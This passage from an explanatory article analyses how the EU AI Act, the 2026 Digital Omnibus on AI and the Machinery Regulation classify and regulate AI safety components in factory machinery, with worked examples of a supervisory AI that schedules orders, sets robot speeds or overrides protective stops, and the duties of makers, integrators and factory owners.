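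A second list includes logic units that ensure safety functions and conventional devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards (European technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. A frozen detection model might belong on this list if authorities decide that it isn't self-evolving.

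### Safety components and human oversight under the AI Act

According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, the AI Act treats an AI system in a product as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by certain EU product laws or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body.

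The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

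A supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling its product an optimiser. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission gave the example of an AI that improves combustion efficiency in a household gas appliance. The AI counts as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

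The draft also treats linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. A system that divides a safety decision between an orchestrator and its agents would therefore still be high-risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. To the extent the risk requires, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee good oversight, which was lacking at Milford Haven even though operators had screens and the power to stop. Under the Commission's draft, adding a person doesn't remove a system's high-risk status.

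### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products by twelve months and those for uses such as employment by sixteen.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as employment |
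| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products; deadline for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The full high-risk rules apply directly to Section A products, such as toys and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the EU relies mainly on each sector's own laws, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. Article 14 therefore won't apply directly to AI safety components in machinery.

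Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, secondary rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until the new requirements apply, AI in machinery must meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements. That period lasts just over 18 months from January 2027, or longer if the Commission is late.

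The Omnibus moved only the machinery law out of Section A. The pressure equipment law remains there, so within the same chemical plant, an AI that protects a pressure vessel could fall directly under the AI Act, while an AI that protects people from a robot would not.

### One supervisory AI in three versions

Suppose a factory uses an AI to supervise six robot cells, each with its own light curtain. The legal requirements that apply to the AI depend on what it can do.

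| What the AI can do | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule orders | General safety rules for the line | Normally not high-risk |
| Set robot speeds | A wrong speed must not create a hazard | Depends on whether it has a safety role and on the type of machine |
| Override a protective stop | Not allowed if it defeats the protection | High-risk if the AI decides when restarting is safe, with requirements to come through the delegated acts |

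**Scheduling orders.** If the scheduler crashes, the robots run out of work and the factory may stop, as happened when a failure in Toyota's ordering system halted fourteen plants. But a stationary robot rarely endangers anyone, and both laws address harm rather than lost output, so most of their duties don't apply to the scheduler. The company must still support its staff's knowledge of AI, because that duty also covers ordinary AI systems.

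The answer could change if the scheduler also controls something that is dangerous to stop, such as a reactor's cooling. It also changes if the AI assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits, for example by giving urgent jobs to the fastest packers. That counts as a high-risk use in employment, and Article 14 applies to it directly from December 2027. Such a scheduler can therefore face stricter AI rules than one that could halt the whole factory.

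An AI that sets machine speeds can ruin parts, but its errors shouldn't endanger anyone if the safety system enforces a safe maximum speed, as on the packing line. The AI is then probably only optimising performance.

If nothing enforces a speed limit, a wrong speed from the AI could injure someone, which makes the AI a safety component under the AI Act. It still might not be high-risk, because an ordinary robot cell is on neither of the Machinery Regulation's lists and doesn't need outside assessment. But the Machinery Regulation still requires that errors in control logic create no hazard, so the manufacturer couldn't lawfully sell the cell without an enforced limit. If the cell includes a listed machine, such as certain manually loaded presses, the Commission's draft suggests that the AI is high-risk even where the manufacturer is allowed to assess the machine itself.

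When an AI slows a robot as people approach, slowing down is the protective measure. If that AI is self-evolving, a notified body must assess it, and it is high-risk.

**Overriding a protective stop.** Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and once a machine receives a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping. An AI that cancels the stop while a hand is in the light curtain breaks these rules, even if an operator approves. Maintenance staff may run a machine with a protective device disabled, but normally only in a special mode with reduced risk and while someone holds down a control.

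A more limited version could be lawful. After a stop, the AI might use cameras to check that the cell is empty and then permit a restart. The Machinery Regulation allows automatic restarts that don't lead to a hazardous situation. But the AI would be performing a safety function, so a notified body must assess it if it is self-evolving. The emergency stop must work in every mode, including any mode the AI selects.

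### Maker, integrator and factory owner

Suppose one company makes a robot arm, an integrator builds it into a line, a software company supplies the orchestrator, and the factory owner writes the orchestrator's instructions. On its own, the arm may count as partly completed machinery, meaning it can't yet perform a specific application. Its maker must then meet the relevant safety requirements and give the integrator assembly instructions and a declaration.

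If the integrator sells the finished line under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the whole line and must carry out the risk assessment, compile the technical file, declare conformity and attach the CE mark. If the factory assembles the line for its own use, the factory takes on these duties.

A software company that sells a safety function as a separate product is the manufacturer of a safety component. But if it supplies only a general language model, the Machinery Regulation doesn't make it a manufacturer. The integrator is then responsible for a production line that includes a model it may not be able to inspect.

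Article 25 of the AI Act addresses this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on information and technical access. But it no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machinery, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect it. They also don't have to reflect Article 26, which requires employers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI and to inform workers' representatives before using it. National workplace safety law still binds the factory owner, but an integrator that needs test results or notice of model updates should require them in its contract.

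### When a software change makes someone a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of business takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part and must have its conformity assessed again. A software change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
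- It requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A packing line runs at 40 to 60 cartons a minute. Monthly model updates don't give its owner a manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer planned for them and assessed their risks. Neither does a new instruction that makes the orchestrator run the line at 58 cartons a minute instead of 52, because the line is already safe at both speeds. But the owner does take on those duties for the line by raising the maximum to 80, if the change requires a second light curtain and a modified safety controller.

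If the faster line needs only its existing light curtain moved further back, the change may not be a substantial modification under the wording of the last condition, because the owner hasn't added a protective device. But the change has increased the risk, and people would be in danger if the owner left the curtain where it was.

The companies may also disagree about who changed what. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to the software installed on them, and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A language model in the cloud isn't installed on the machine, so its supplier could update it without the change appearing in the machine's record. A log that includes the model version, like the packing line's, would help to show these updates.

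### One law or two for machinery?

Manufacturers argue that the two laws make them do similar work twice. A company that makes a machine-learning system for detecting people would have had to assess the system's risks and keep records under both laws. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for one year, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Regulation's recitals, so many have few people to do this work.

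The Omnibus only partly supports this case. One recital says the two laws "might lead to overlaps" for machinery. Another says the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, because it addresses risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour. It also says companies can already build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list of product laws delayed the deal on the Omnibus.

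Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls for both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act to keep applying to AI in machinery. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance and bias. Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

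The Machinery Regulation limits self-evolving machines and requires records of their safety decisions, so the article's claim that it contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations is too strong. The AI Act's rules for toys and medical devices start on the same date in August 2028, so the two-year limbo the article criticizes is also only partly about machinery. But makers of toys and medical devices can already read the requirements they will have to meet, while machinery makers are waiting for the Commission to finish theirs.

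The forklift example is still a strong argument for better rules. Even if the brake's AI recorded its decisions, the Machinery Regulation allows those records to be used only to show national authorities that the machinery conforms. It gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them, and the Omnibus doesn't expressly require the Commission to add that right.
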